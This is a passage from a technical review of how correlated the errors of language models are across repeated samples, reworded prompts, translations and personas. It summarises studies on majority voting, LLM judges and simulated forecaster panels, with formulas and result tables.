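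They calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses, which directly tests whether the ratings are independent given the truth. On the balanced part of the benchmark, where half of the responses were correct, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no obvious relationship to model size. With the benchmark's standard prompt, it was 0.89 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.50 for one with 1.7 billion and 0.72 for one with 32 billion. Even for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the formula implies that going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

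The standard model for estimating error rates without labels treats each rating as a separate coin flip. Under this model, every incorrect response has the same chance of being accepted. If that chance is 20%, a judge accepts an incorrect response ten times out of ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Real judges often accept the same incorrect response all ten times. The standard model can fit so many unanimous verdicts only with an error rate close to zero, which is why its error estimates were too low.

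The beta-binomial model gives each response its own chance of acceptance. For incorrect responses, these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with mean $\varepsilon_0$:

$$\pi \sim \text{Beta}\big(\varepsilon_0 s,\ (1-\varepsilon_0)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the false acceptance rate and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same response. Correct responses have a similar distribution with a higher mean. When ρ is large, most responses' chances of being accepted are close to 0 or 1. With $\varepsilon_0$ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, an incorrect response has about a 12% chance of being accepted in all of ten ratings. The model therefore allows for a unanimous verdict to be wrong.

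On the balanced part of the benchmark, the standard model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value, while the beta-binomial model's intervals contained it about 90% of the time. The beta-binomial intervals were about twelve times wider.

The correction does much less for individual answers. Zhang and Martinez simulated judges that wrongly accept 15% of incorrect responses and wrongly reject 10% of correct ones, and compared three ways of classifying a response:

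| Correlation between ratings | One rating | Majority of ten | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.3% |

At a correlation of 0.9, ten ratings classify responses no better than one. Even the error rate is hard to estimate at that correlation. The simulated judges' two error rates add up to 25%, and the beta-binomial estimate was about 19 points too low. A statistical model can't use the count to distinguish an incorrect response accepted ten times from a correct one accepted ten times, because the count is the same for both.

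Labelling a tenth of the responses made the estimated share of correct responses much more accurate but did not improve the ranking of the unlabelled ones. If a judge accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones, as happened in seven of the 42 settings, the unsupervised model ranks the responses backwards. A developer can use this method to learn roughly how unreliable a set of references is, but not to identify which references are wrong.

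### Where repeated draws do help

Voting over repeated draws often works, all the same. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, a vote among nine samples raised mean accuracy from 80.4% to 84.8%:

| Task | One answer | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 72.6% | 80.6% |
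| Mean | 80.4% | 84.8% |

The vote removed more than a fifth of the errors without a second model or labels. As a rough comparison, nine independent sources, each right 80.4% of the time, would vote correctly on about 98% of yes/no questions, which would remove nine tenths of the errors.

A vote picks the model's most common answer, so its accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this limit using released logs of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 attempting 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts per problem, although the correct answer appeared among the 256 attempts on 88% of the problems.

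Only 20% of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of the attempts. So more than half of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong, where the correct answer won because the wrong answers split the remaining votes. This result fits the standard argument for using variants.

All wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same, so a majority vote tends toward the right answer only if each sample is right more than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if this holds on every question, correlation between samples slows the majority's approach to certainty but does not prevent it.

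Repeating the vote does not help catch a mistake when the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined votes over plans for multi-step computer tasks. When Qwen3.5-9B's most common plan was wrong, a fresh set of samples produced the same wrong winner on 24 of 25 tasks. Many of these plans were well formed but used the wrong tool or connected two steps incorrectly.

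### Errors that every draw repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined the extreme case. An error is self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and fifteen further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

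Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, which vary between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but repeated sampling can expose a smaller share of them.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that flags answers when a model's samples disagree. Its score for separating wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost from the definition, since these errors produce no disagreement to detect. The more informative finding concerns a different model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. (The Llama model is five times larger, so some of that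 difference is probably ability rather than independence.)

A model can often agree with itself even when its accuracy is poor. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that graduate students had collected at temperature 1.0, with 50 samples per question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less and was slightly more accurate. The students' records lacked the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more, although the two models were equally accurate.

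### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these measurements come from small models or models that answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning could make samples more independent by letting each one reach its answer differently, or it could lead them all to the same answer.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks, eight times per question in each mode, at temperature 0.6. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers chosen at random would match. This probability was higher with reasoning on for both models on all five benchmarks. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems and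 from 0.61 to 0.74 on graduate-level science questions.

A reasoning model may get only the hardest questions wrong, and those may lead to the same mistake in either mode. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that both modes had answered wrongly at least twice. Reasoning raised the probability of a match in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few such questions.

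Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. These two effects roughly cancelled in the vote. On the mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors both for the four models with reasoning and for the four without. On the other benchmarks, it removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without.

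Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave a high probability to the answer itself, that answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off but less likely to be correct with reasoning on.

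For a developer who wants a peer reference, a reasoning model needs correcting less often, but when it does make a mistake, a second sample is more likely to repeat it. It is not yet known whether this holds for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence is an exploratory check by Ding on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, which also found high agreement on wrong answers.

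## Changing the wording, the examples or the method asked for

A new prompt, unlike a new seed, changes the probabilities the model samples from. It can therefore correct mistakes that resampling repeats, if those mistakes depend on something in the prompt.

Developers build prompt ensembles from three kinds of change, often without separating them:

| Change | Mistake it could remove | Example |
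|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Misreading | The model takes "how many more" as a request for a total |
| New worked examples or answer format | A habit tied to the format | The model favours whichever option comes first |
| A different method of solution | A bad solution path | In the shop problem, the model treats a 20% rise and a 20% cut as cancelling |

None of these changes gives the model a fact it lacks. If a model learned the wrong year for an obscure treaty in training, it will probably give that year whatever the phrasing, format or method. The wording may affect which year it gives, though, if it learned both the right year and a wrong one.

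### The same question in other words

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrases on 13 models and four benchmarks, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and filters removed those that stayed too close to the original wording or changed the meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and confirmed that 92–98% had the same meaning. The models always took the most probable token, so any change in an answer came from the wording.

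Whether a model answered a question correctly often depended on the wording. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38% of the questions in their original wording, but only 25% in every wording. Some models correctly answered up to 30% more of the questions in at least one wording than in the original.

Voting over the wordings did not capture this knowledge. The vote was more accurate than the original wording in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, and less accurate in 39. On average, its accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

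GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show why. The vote corrected 7.2% of the questions that the model had failed under the original wording, and spoiled 11.3% of those it had got right. Out of 1,040 questions, that is about 46 gained and 45 lost. GPT-4o did worse, recovering 3.6% of its failures and losing 31.9% of its correct answers. (A failure here can be a refusal to answer as well as a wrong answer.)

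Bad paraphrases explain part of the loss. When a second checking model also had to approve each paraphrase of the school mathematics problems, the vote beat the original wording for 8 of 15 models. The study doesn't compare this voting with repeated sampling, and on the factual questions its grading doesn't distinguish two matching wrong answers from two different ones. It shows that voting over paraphrases is a weak way to improve accuracy, but it doesn't give an error correlation.

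Faghih and colleagues also had the model write several paraphrases and then give one answer with all of them in view. They count this as an improvement for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined far fewer questions. Guessing instead of abstaining usually makes a model a worse reference.

Multiple-choice questions leave less room for variation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested six wordings of each question and found that the average model gave the same answer to all six on about 70–85% of questions.

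Translation is the most thorough way to reword a prompt, since it changes nearly every token. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), samples in the same language agreed with each other more than samples in different languages did. This could mean that the model makes different errors in different languages, or only that it is weaker in some languages.

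*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) has better evidence of a benefit. Combining Qwen2.5-14B's answer probabilities across languages gave 77.0% accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, higher than in any single language. The model's probabilities were more spread out on questions it got wrong, so languages in which it was confident could outweigh those in which it was unsure. Combining languages would not correct a mistake that the model makes confidently in all of them. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) also warns that a model can be consistent across languages and still often wrong.

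Stronger models may also vary less. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral did so on 50.0%. Ballot questions have no correct answer, so these figures measure variation rather than error. If the same holds for factual questions, asking the strongest models a question again in another language will mostly produce the same answer.

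### Worked examples and answer formats

In *Ask Me Anything*, an early test of prompt ensembles, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They first took the standard prompts of the time, made five versions for each task by swapping the worked examples, and took a majority vote of the answers. On CommitmentBank, which tests whether a passage supports a statement, the vote was right 39.3% of the time, 2.2 percentage points above the average prompt. On RTE, a similar task, it was right 54.5% of the time, 2 points below the average prompt.

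Arora and colleagues attributed this partly to shared errors. The prompts' error sets overlapped by an average of 42% when the examples varied and 40% when the template varied. The error sets of two independent prompts that are each right 60% of the time would overlap by 25%.

That comparison probably overstates the dependence, because overlap rises with the error rate. Two independent prompts with 39.3% accuracy, the vote's accuracy on CommitmentBank, would overlap by 44%. At 54.5%, the accuracy on RTE, they would overlap by 29%. Some of the extra 69% therefore reflects the prompts' low accuracy rather than dependence between them.

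Arora and colleagues' method first changes the format of the task. For example, the task might be to judge the statement "John went to the park" from the passage "John invited Mark to watch Jurassic Park with his family at the theater". One prompt has the model turn the statement into a question, "Did John go to the park?", and a second has it answer that question from the passage. Together they form a chain, and the answer "no" counts as a vote for "false". Other chains use different worked examples or a different style of question, such as "Where did John go?". Each task gets three to six chains.

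Asking open questions instead of asking for "True" or "False" raised average accuracy on three tasks from 41.7% to 71.5%. A likely reason is that open questions were about a thousand times more common in a sample of the training text. A single well-chosen prompt removes this large format bias without any voting.

To combine the chains, Arora and colleagues used weak supervision, a family of methods that estimates the accuracy of several noisy sources without labels. The simplest version needs three prompts and a yes/no task. Code each vote $v_i$ as +1 or −1, and let $a_i$ be twice prompt $i$'s accuracy minus 1. If both answers are equally common and equally easy, and errors are independent given the truth, the average product of two prompts' votes is $a_i a_j$. Three such products are enough to solve for each accuracy:

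$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[v_1v_2]\;\mathbb{E}[v_1v_3]}{\mathbb{E}[v_2v_3]}}$$

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $a_1$ is 0.8 and prompt 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others. (It also assumes that the prompts are better than chance, since the negative root fits equally well.)

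The full method also estimates which prompts depend on each other. It uses the inverse of the votes' covariance matrix to find pairs that agree more than their accuracies can explain, and avoids counting their votes as independent evidence. This works when some prompts are more closely related than others. But an error that all the prompts share equally raises every agreement rate, and therefore every estimated accuracy. For example, three identical copies of one prompt agree 100% of the time, so the formula above would estimate that each is 100% accurate.

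Weak supervision still did better than majority voting. It was at least as good on 16 of 20 tasks, with a largest gain of 8.7 points and a largest loss of 1.0. The results for GPT-J show where combining chains helped:

| Task | Source of the answer | Ordinary prompt | Average chain | Chains combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Supplied text | 58.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 |
| CommitmentBank | Supplied text | 25.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
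| DROP | Supplied text | 32.3 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| Natural Questions | Memory | 13.7 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| WebQuestions | Memory | 29.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

The improvement from the third column to the fourth comes from better prompts, and the rest comes from combining them. Combining the chains added 13 points on RTE and almost nothing on the two tests of factual recall. Chains could abstain, which lowers some of the averages and so exaggerates the benefit of combining. The last three rows use a majority vote because weak supervision is awkward with open-ended answers.

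When the answer is in the supplied text, a mistake is often a misreading, and rewording the question can lead the model to the right sentence. But if the model has to recall the answer from its weights, all the chains draw on the same memory. On WebQuestions, having the model write out relevant background first helped it recall more, but the chains still didn't correct one another. Developers can therefore expect prompt variants to help more with checking a summary against a document than with checking a fact from memory.

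Changing the order of the answers is the format change with the clearest mechanism. Suppose a judge compares two responses and prefers the right one in either order on 75% of pairs, whichever comes first on 20%, and the wrong one in either order on 5%. If the order is random, the judge is right 85% of the time. Repeating the comparison in the same order adds no information. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, its two verdicts agree on 80% of pairs, and 94% of those agreed verdicts are right. The swap exposes every error caused by position, but it can't detect the 5% of pairs where the judge prefers the wrong response in both orders.

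Position bias is common. All nine judge models in Kohli's panel favoured the response labelled A on a preference task, despite an instruction against doing so. But when Kohli changed the prompt wording, the label order or the temperature for the whole panel, the nine judges' votes remained equivalent to between 1.94 and 2.18 independent votes. These figures reflect correlations between different models, and they suggest that habits tied to the prompt were not the main source of the models' shared errors.

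Hossain and colleagues ran five open models as judges in two formats. The judge either chose directly between two responses or rated each on a scale and then compared the ratings. On the RewardBench preference data, the correlation between one model's errors in the two formats was 0.078 lower than the correlation between two different models' errors. On a second dataset, it was 0.19 higher.

On a subset of 400 RewardBench pairs, the direct judges were right 66% of the time and the rating judges about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the five rating judges to the five direct ones raised the effective number from 2.8 to 3.8 but lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 70.5% to 60.3%. Hossain and colleagues counted ties as errors, but splitting the ties evenly would still leave the larger panel at about 67%. The rating format mostly added noise, like the coin flips in the earlier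 example.

### A different method of solution

A prompt can also tell the model how to solve the problem. Lau, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, developed a way to choose a varied set of such prompts. GPT-4o writes 200 candidates. A sentence-embedding model turns each into a vector of length 1, so that prompts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The method also measures each prompt's accuracy $u_i$ on a small set of labelled questions. The score for a set of prompts, with their vectors as the rows of a matrix $R$, simplifies to

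$$\log\det(RR^{\top}) + \alpha\sum_i u_i$$

The first term measures the volume that the vectors enclose, and α sets the weight of accuracy relative to variety. For two prompts, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their cosine similarity, so it is 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9 and 0.75 when the similarity is 0.5. The method starts with one prompt and keeps adding whichever candidate raises the score most.

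Before testing the selection method, Lau and colleagues compared seven fixed reasoning prompts with plain resampling. The model was Qwen2-MATH-1.5B, which answered competition mathematics problems with seven votes each:

| Source of the seven votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning prompt, resampled | 55.76% |
| One reasoning prompt, resampled (average over the seven) | 56.55% |
| Seven different reasoning prompts | 57.31% |

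About half of the 1.55-point gain came from using any reasoning prompt, and mixing the prompts added the other 0.76 points. The optimized sets did better than the other ensembles at every size tested. Nine prompts scored nearly 10 points higher than a single answer, though some of that gain is the ordinary benefit of voting.

*Dipper*'s selection score measures how different the instructions are, and two very different instructions can lead to the same wrong solution. Lau and colleagues do not report error correlations. They found that ensembles with more prompts were more accurate but produced fewer distinct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompts helped by making the answers more varied. The selection also relies on labelled questions, which a developer looking for peer references may not have.

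*ESPO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, tested pairs of prompts on 500 examples, using instructions generated by four strategies. The average correlation between the two prompts' correctness was 0.48. At that correlation, no number of prompts would be worth more than 2.1 independent sources. The paper does not compare this result with two runs of the same prompt, so some or all of the independence may come from sampling or from weaker prompts.

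Nitarach did compare varied prompts with resampling on his 50 olympiad problems. Eight samples of the original prompt solved 39.3 problems on average. He wrote three alternative prompts, which told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to classify the problem and then apply a standard technique. When each was used alone for all eight votes, they solved 37, 39 and 36 problems respectively. An equal mix of the four prompts solved 38, very close to the average of their separate scores, so mixing them had no visible benefit.

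The safer conclusion from Nitarach's results is that any benefit from mixing methods was too small to detect. He concludes that more prompt diversity makes performance worse. But his other two mixtures, which kept more copies of the original prompt, both solved 40 problems, and single runs vary too much to support a trend. A prompt that had the model write code solved 41 problems in one run, 38 in the next and 34 in the third.

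The Fermi study tested methods directly against the shared error. In one arm, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a five-member team one of five templates:

- multiply a short chain of estimated factors;
- start from a similar quantity of known size and adjust it by a ratio;
- find a firm lower and upper bound and take their geometric middle;
- write an equation that produces the right units, then fill in the numbers;
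- label every quantity as known, bounded or too uncertain to use, and work around the uncertain ones.

To estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago, one member might multiply households by pianos per household, while another might start from the number of people in a similar trade. The team's error fell by 4.6%, and the variance of the shared error fell by about 10%, from 5.12 to 4.62. The variance of the residual error rose from 3.98 to 4.53, but averaging reduces the residual error.

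A useful change should produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The arm was one of six, and after correction for multiple tests the p-value was 0.089. With medians instead of means it was 0.306. The team also consisted of five different models, so the result doesn't show that five templates would separate the errors of one model. No arm gave every member the same alternative template, so variety may have helped, or some of the templates may simply have been better. These templates, like the study's other prompts, asked for the final number before the working.

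Partway through the same study, Fortuna and Bertalanič changed the prompt. The original was short and told the model to reason step by step, while the new one spelled out how to break a quantity into factors and track the units. Six models ran under both, which allows an unplanned comparison within single models. The new prompt lowered the error of a single answer by 0.20 orders of magnitude, about twice the improvement that the five templates brought to a team.

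Using a second prompt did much less for independence. In those six models, errors in draws from the same run, which shared a prompt, had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, averaging 0.92. Pooling draws from both prompts lowered the average to 0.86. This raises the effective number of independent estimates from an unlimited supply of draws from 1.1 to 1.2. Models that had used only one prompt showed almost no such difference between runs, so the change of prompt probably caused the drop. The comparison covers only two prompts, but it includes a same-prompt baseline, which *ESPO* lacks.

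### When the context changes

None of the changes so far alter the facts in the prompt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading material in *Illusions of Confidence?* to test whether answers that are stable under resampling are stable in general. They collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. With misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the prompt showed several peers naming Jacob Palis.

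The size of the fall depends on the context. In the main experiments, with one piece of misleading material, the same model usually kept between two thirds and nine tenths of its correct answers. Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which ones, so they tested the model on related facts, about eight for each question. Their neighbour-consistency score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the $m$ related questions:

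$$S = \hat p_{\text{main}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

All the main questions in the comparison had a share of 1, meaning that all thirty samples gave the same answer, so only the few related questions separated them. When simulated peers supplied the misleading material, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed the same pattern.

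So unanimous samples, used as a peer reference, don't show how easily the model's answer could be changed. Changing the context to produce variants is also risky, because it can turn a right answer wrong as well as dislodge a wrong one. Xu and colleagues tested only answers that were initially correct, using contexts that pushed towards a falsehood, so their experiment doesn't show how often a stable wrong answer would change.

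The score requires the correct answers to the related questions, which a developer without labels doesn't have. The developer could still ask those questions and look for contradictions between the answers. If a model gives one year for a treaty and a later year for the war that the treaty ended, at least one answer is wrong, even if every sample repeats both.

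## Giving each variant a different persona

Different personas are meant to change what the model attends to, not just how the question is worded, so that each persona gets different items wrong. The same model may look first at a contract's termination clause when answering as a tax lawyer, and at the payment schedule when answering as an accountant. If each persona catches something the other misses, their answers can be used to check each other.

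The objection to personas is that they add no knowledge. A persona affects which parts of the model's knowledge are used in the answer and how the answer sounds. Like other changes of prompt, it is therefore more likely to catch an error the model made by misreading than one based on something false it learned in training.

### What a persona would have to change

One more term adapts the earlier error formula to personas:

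$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + d_{jk} + u_{jk}$$

The new term, $d_{jk}$, is the further error that persona $k$ makes on item $j$ every time, and $c_j$ is now the error that all personas share. Let $A$, $D$ and $B$ be the variances of $c_j$, $d_{jk}$ and $u_{jk}$, and suppose that the errors specific to each persona are unrelated to one another. The average of one draw from each of $K$ personas then has an expected squared error of

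$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{D+B}{K}$$

Personas could affect these terms in two quite different ways, as some invented figures with no overall bias show:

| | $A$ | $D$ | $B$ | Error correlation | Squared error, one draw | Squared error, average of thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.903 |
| Personas replace shared error | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.613 |
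| Personas add errors of their own | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0.913 |

The error correlation falls in both cases, but only the first helps. In the second, the personas add new mistakes without removing the old ones, much as the coin flips did in the earlier panel. A good test therefore has to compare a pool of personas with an equal number of plain draws, which few studies do.

### Two panels of simulated economists

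*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025), a study from the Bank of Italy, comes close. It had GPT-4o fill in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters as 2,368 different economists. The survey asks experts every quarter to forecast euro-area inflation, core inflation, economic growth and unemployment. The study covered 50 rounds from 2013 to 2025, producing 118,400 simulated responses.

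The personas came from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of people with some expertise. Iadisernia and Camassa searched it for monetary policy terms and removed descriptions that named real people. They then dropped near-duplicates and had a smaller model check that each remaining persona was neutral, concerned with the euro area and knowledgeable about monetary policy. One of the personas they kept was a financial economist who studies how closely the euro area's economic cycle follows that of the United States.

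Each prompt contained the date, the persona, the central bank's latest press release and some current economic figures. The temperature was 1. As a control, the model also answered every round 100 times with the persona left out and everything else unchanged.

The personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. The typical error with personas was within 0.01 percentage points of the error without them (p = 0.31), and the two error distributions were statistically indistinguishable.

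The simulated economists also barely disagreed with one another. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecasts within a round, in percentage points, for the median round:

| Forecast | Personas | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

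The prompt asked for one decimal place, so a standard deviation of 0.030 is what you would get if nine in ten economist personas gave the same figure and the tenth was off by 0.1. Even this small spread may not come from the personas, because repeated runs of a single prompt also vary at temperature 1. Iadisernia and Camassa don't report the spread of the control runs, so the two can't be compared.

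When forecasts are this close together, nearly all of their error is shared. Some of that error is unavoidable because it comes from events that nobody foresaw. For inflation in the following year, the human median was off by 1.00 point on average and the personas' median by 0.95. The human forecasters disagreed with each other about six times as much as the personas did on this forecast, but their median was no more accurate.

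The filtering limits how far the null result generalizes. It removed any persona with an opinion, such as a technologist who thought central banks were holding back growth, and these were the most likely to disagree. The model also gave numbers without working through an argument, so a persona had little opportunity to lead it to a different answer.

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion from the corresponding American survey. They based their personas on the real panelists, whose names the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes. Each prompt gave GPT-4o mini a name, degree, university, employer, job title and country of origin, along with up-to-date economic data and the panel's previous median forecasts. The comparison prompt described the model as a survey participant but left out the personal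 details.

Without the personal details, forecast errors across 22 economic variables were on average 14% larger for the current quarter and 6% larger for four quarters ahead. But only 5 of the 44 differences were statistically significant, and for 7 variables the current-quarter forecast was more accurate without the details. One of the largest differences was for real consumer spending, where the model's current-quarter error was already about 15 times the human panel's. Leaving that variable out reduces the averages to 11% and 3%.

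The other inputs mattered far more. When Hansen and colleagues also removed the economic data and the previous forecasts, the average error was almost nine times as large for the current quarter and two and a half times as large four quarters ahead.

The two studies disagree about a modest effect, and several differences between them could explain why. They used different models, and Hansen and colleagues do not say how many runs of the generic prompt went into each median, so the personas and the generic prompt may not have been sampled equally. The kind of persona may matter most. A real name and employer can lead the model to draw on training text about that person or firm, possibly including published forecasts. PersonaHub's economists are anonymous, so there is no such text about them. If this is the reason, the real identities helped by supplying information, and a developer couldn't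 expect the same benefit from an invented "cautious economist".

Hansen and colleagues have a different explanation for the benefit. They argue that each human forecaster has a systematic bias that depends partly on background, and that the personal details help the model reproduce it. But copying someone's bias should make a forecast more like that person's, not necessarily more accurate. Personas might still improve a peer reference if their different biases cancel out. Hansen and colleagues report that their synthetic panel reproduces the spread of the human panel, although at temperature 1 some of that spread would appear without personas.

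Information also seems to be the main source of variety in other simulations of economic expectations. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) gave thousands of simulated households and experts personal characteristics, prior expectations and knowledge, then removed these one at a time. Prior expectations were critical for reproducing the differences between people, but even the full simulation varied less than the human respondents did. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used personas to predict particular finance chiefs' survey answers, and found that how well the predictions matched depended on the information in the prompt, which could include the same person's past answers.

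Persona choice can still affect accuracy. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), a model forecasting employment by industry had an average squared error of 1,335 when prompted as a general researcher and 2,797 when prompted as an AI researcher. The medians were much closer, at 1,278 and 1,216, so a few industries must account for most of the gap. Combining a specialist persona with the general one gave more accurate forecasts than the specialist alone, but never as accurate as the general persona alone.

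### Teams ranked from most alike to most different

If variety among personas is what helps, a team of very different personas should do better than a team of similar ones. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on their 23 open-weight models. They wrote 50 extreme personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and ranked every possible team of three from most similar to most different.

For the ranking, they fed the sentence "You are" followed by the persona into each model and averaged the model's internal states into a vector. They then compared the vectors much as *Dipper* compared those of its prompts. If the three pairs in a team have cosine similarities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the team's score is the determinant of the similarity matrix:

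$$1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$$

A team of three personas scores 0.03 if their similarities are all 0.9, and 0.5 if they are all 0.5. Each model has its own ranking of the 19,600 possible teams. Ferreira and colleagues took eleven teams from each ranking: the most alike, the most different and nine spread between them. They called these teams the rungs of a ladder.

The teams debated. All three members answered separately, read one another's answers and revised their own in two further rounds, and a majority vote then settled the multiple-choice and mathematics questions. The controls were debates of the same size without personas. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, that came with using personas:

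| Task | Most alike | Most different |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| Academic multiple choice | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| Commonsense multiple choice | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Factual claims in biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Averaged over the models, personas lowered accuracy on all four of these tasks, a loss that Ferreira and colleagues call a "persona tax". Teams with the most varied personas lost less than teams with the most similar ones. Some individual models were exceptions, including one that gained from personas. On simple arithmetic, where most models were already near their ceiling, the most varied personas made almost no difference. After debating, even the most varied teams averaged 81.9% on the four automatically scored tasks, while a plain vote of nine samples reached 84.8%.

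The first-round answers do not support reading the partial recovery as evidence that varied personas make different mistakes. In that round the members had not yet seen one another's work, so their answers were as separate as peer references would be. The rate at which they disagreed had no relationship to the team's rung (the average rank correlation was −0.01), so teams with more varied personas did not give more varied answers. Disagreement is not the same as error correlation, but if varied personas had been failing on different items, they should have disagreed more often.

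The recovery could simply reflect which personas were in the most-alike team. Each model had only one such team, and three near-copies of an unhelpful persona would perform poorly whether or not sameness itself does any harm. Extreme personas probably also exaggerate the loss, since a persona that speaks in koans is poorly suited to word problems. The ladder does not show how much three sensible professional personas would lose.

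The accuracy figures are also less relevant to peer references because, after the first round, members can talk one another into or out of a mistake. The first-round disagreement is more useful to a developer who wants references that never see one another's answers.

### A panel of readers

The best measurements in favour of personas come from *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, whose system decides which of two stories is more like a third. It used 18 personas of practitioners with a particular way of reading, such as a psychoanalyst or a postcolonial critic, and 13 of lay readers, such as a taxi driver, a nurse and a sixteenth-century pirate. Three open-weight models played all of them on 200 development items.

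Across all three models pooled, a single practitioner was right slightly less often than a single lay reader (71.0% against 71.7%). But the practitioners' errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46), and their majority vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%). This fits the hope behind using personas, that weaker members can make a better panel because their mistakes overlap less.

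The pooled figures mix the effect of the personas with the effect of using three different models. Within each model, the pattern is less consistent:

| Model | Personas | One persona | Majority vote | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Practitioners | 69.2% | 74.2% | 0.37 |
| | Lay readers | 69.6% | 73.5% | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Practitioners | 71.0% | 74.1% | 0.52 |
| | Lay readers | 73.1% | 74.5% | 0.62 |
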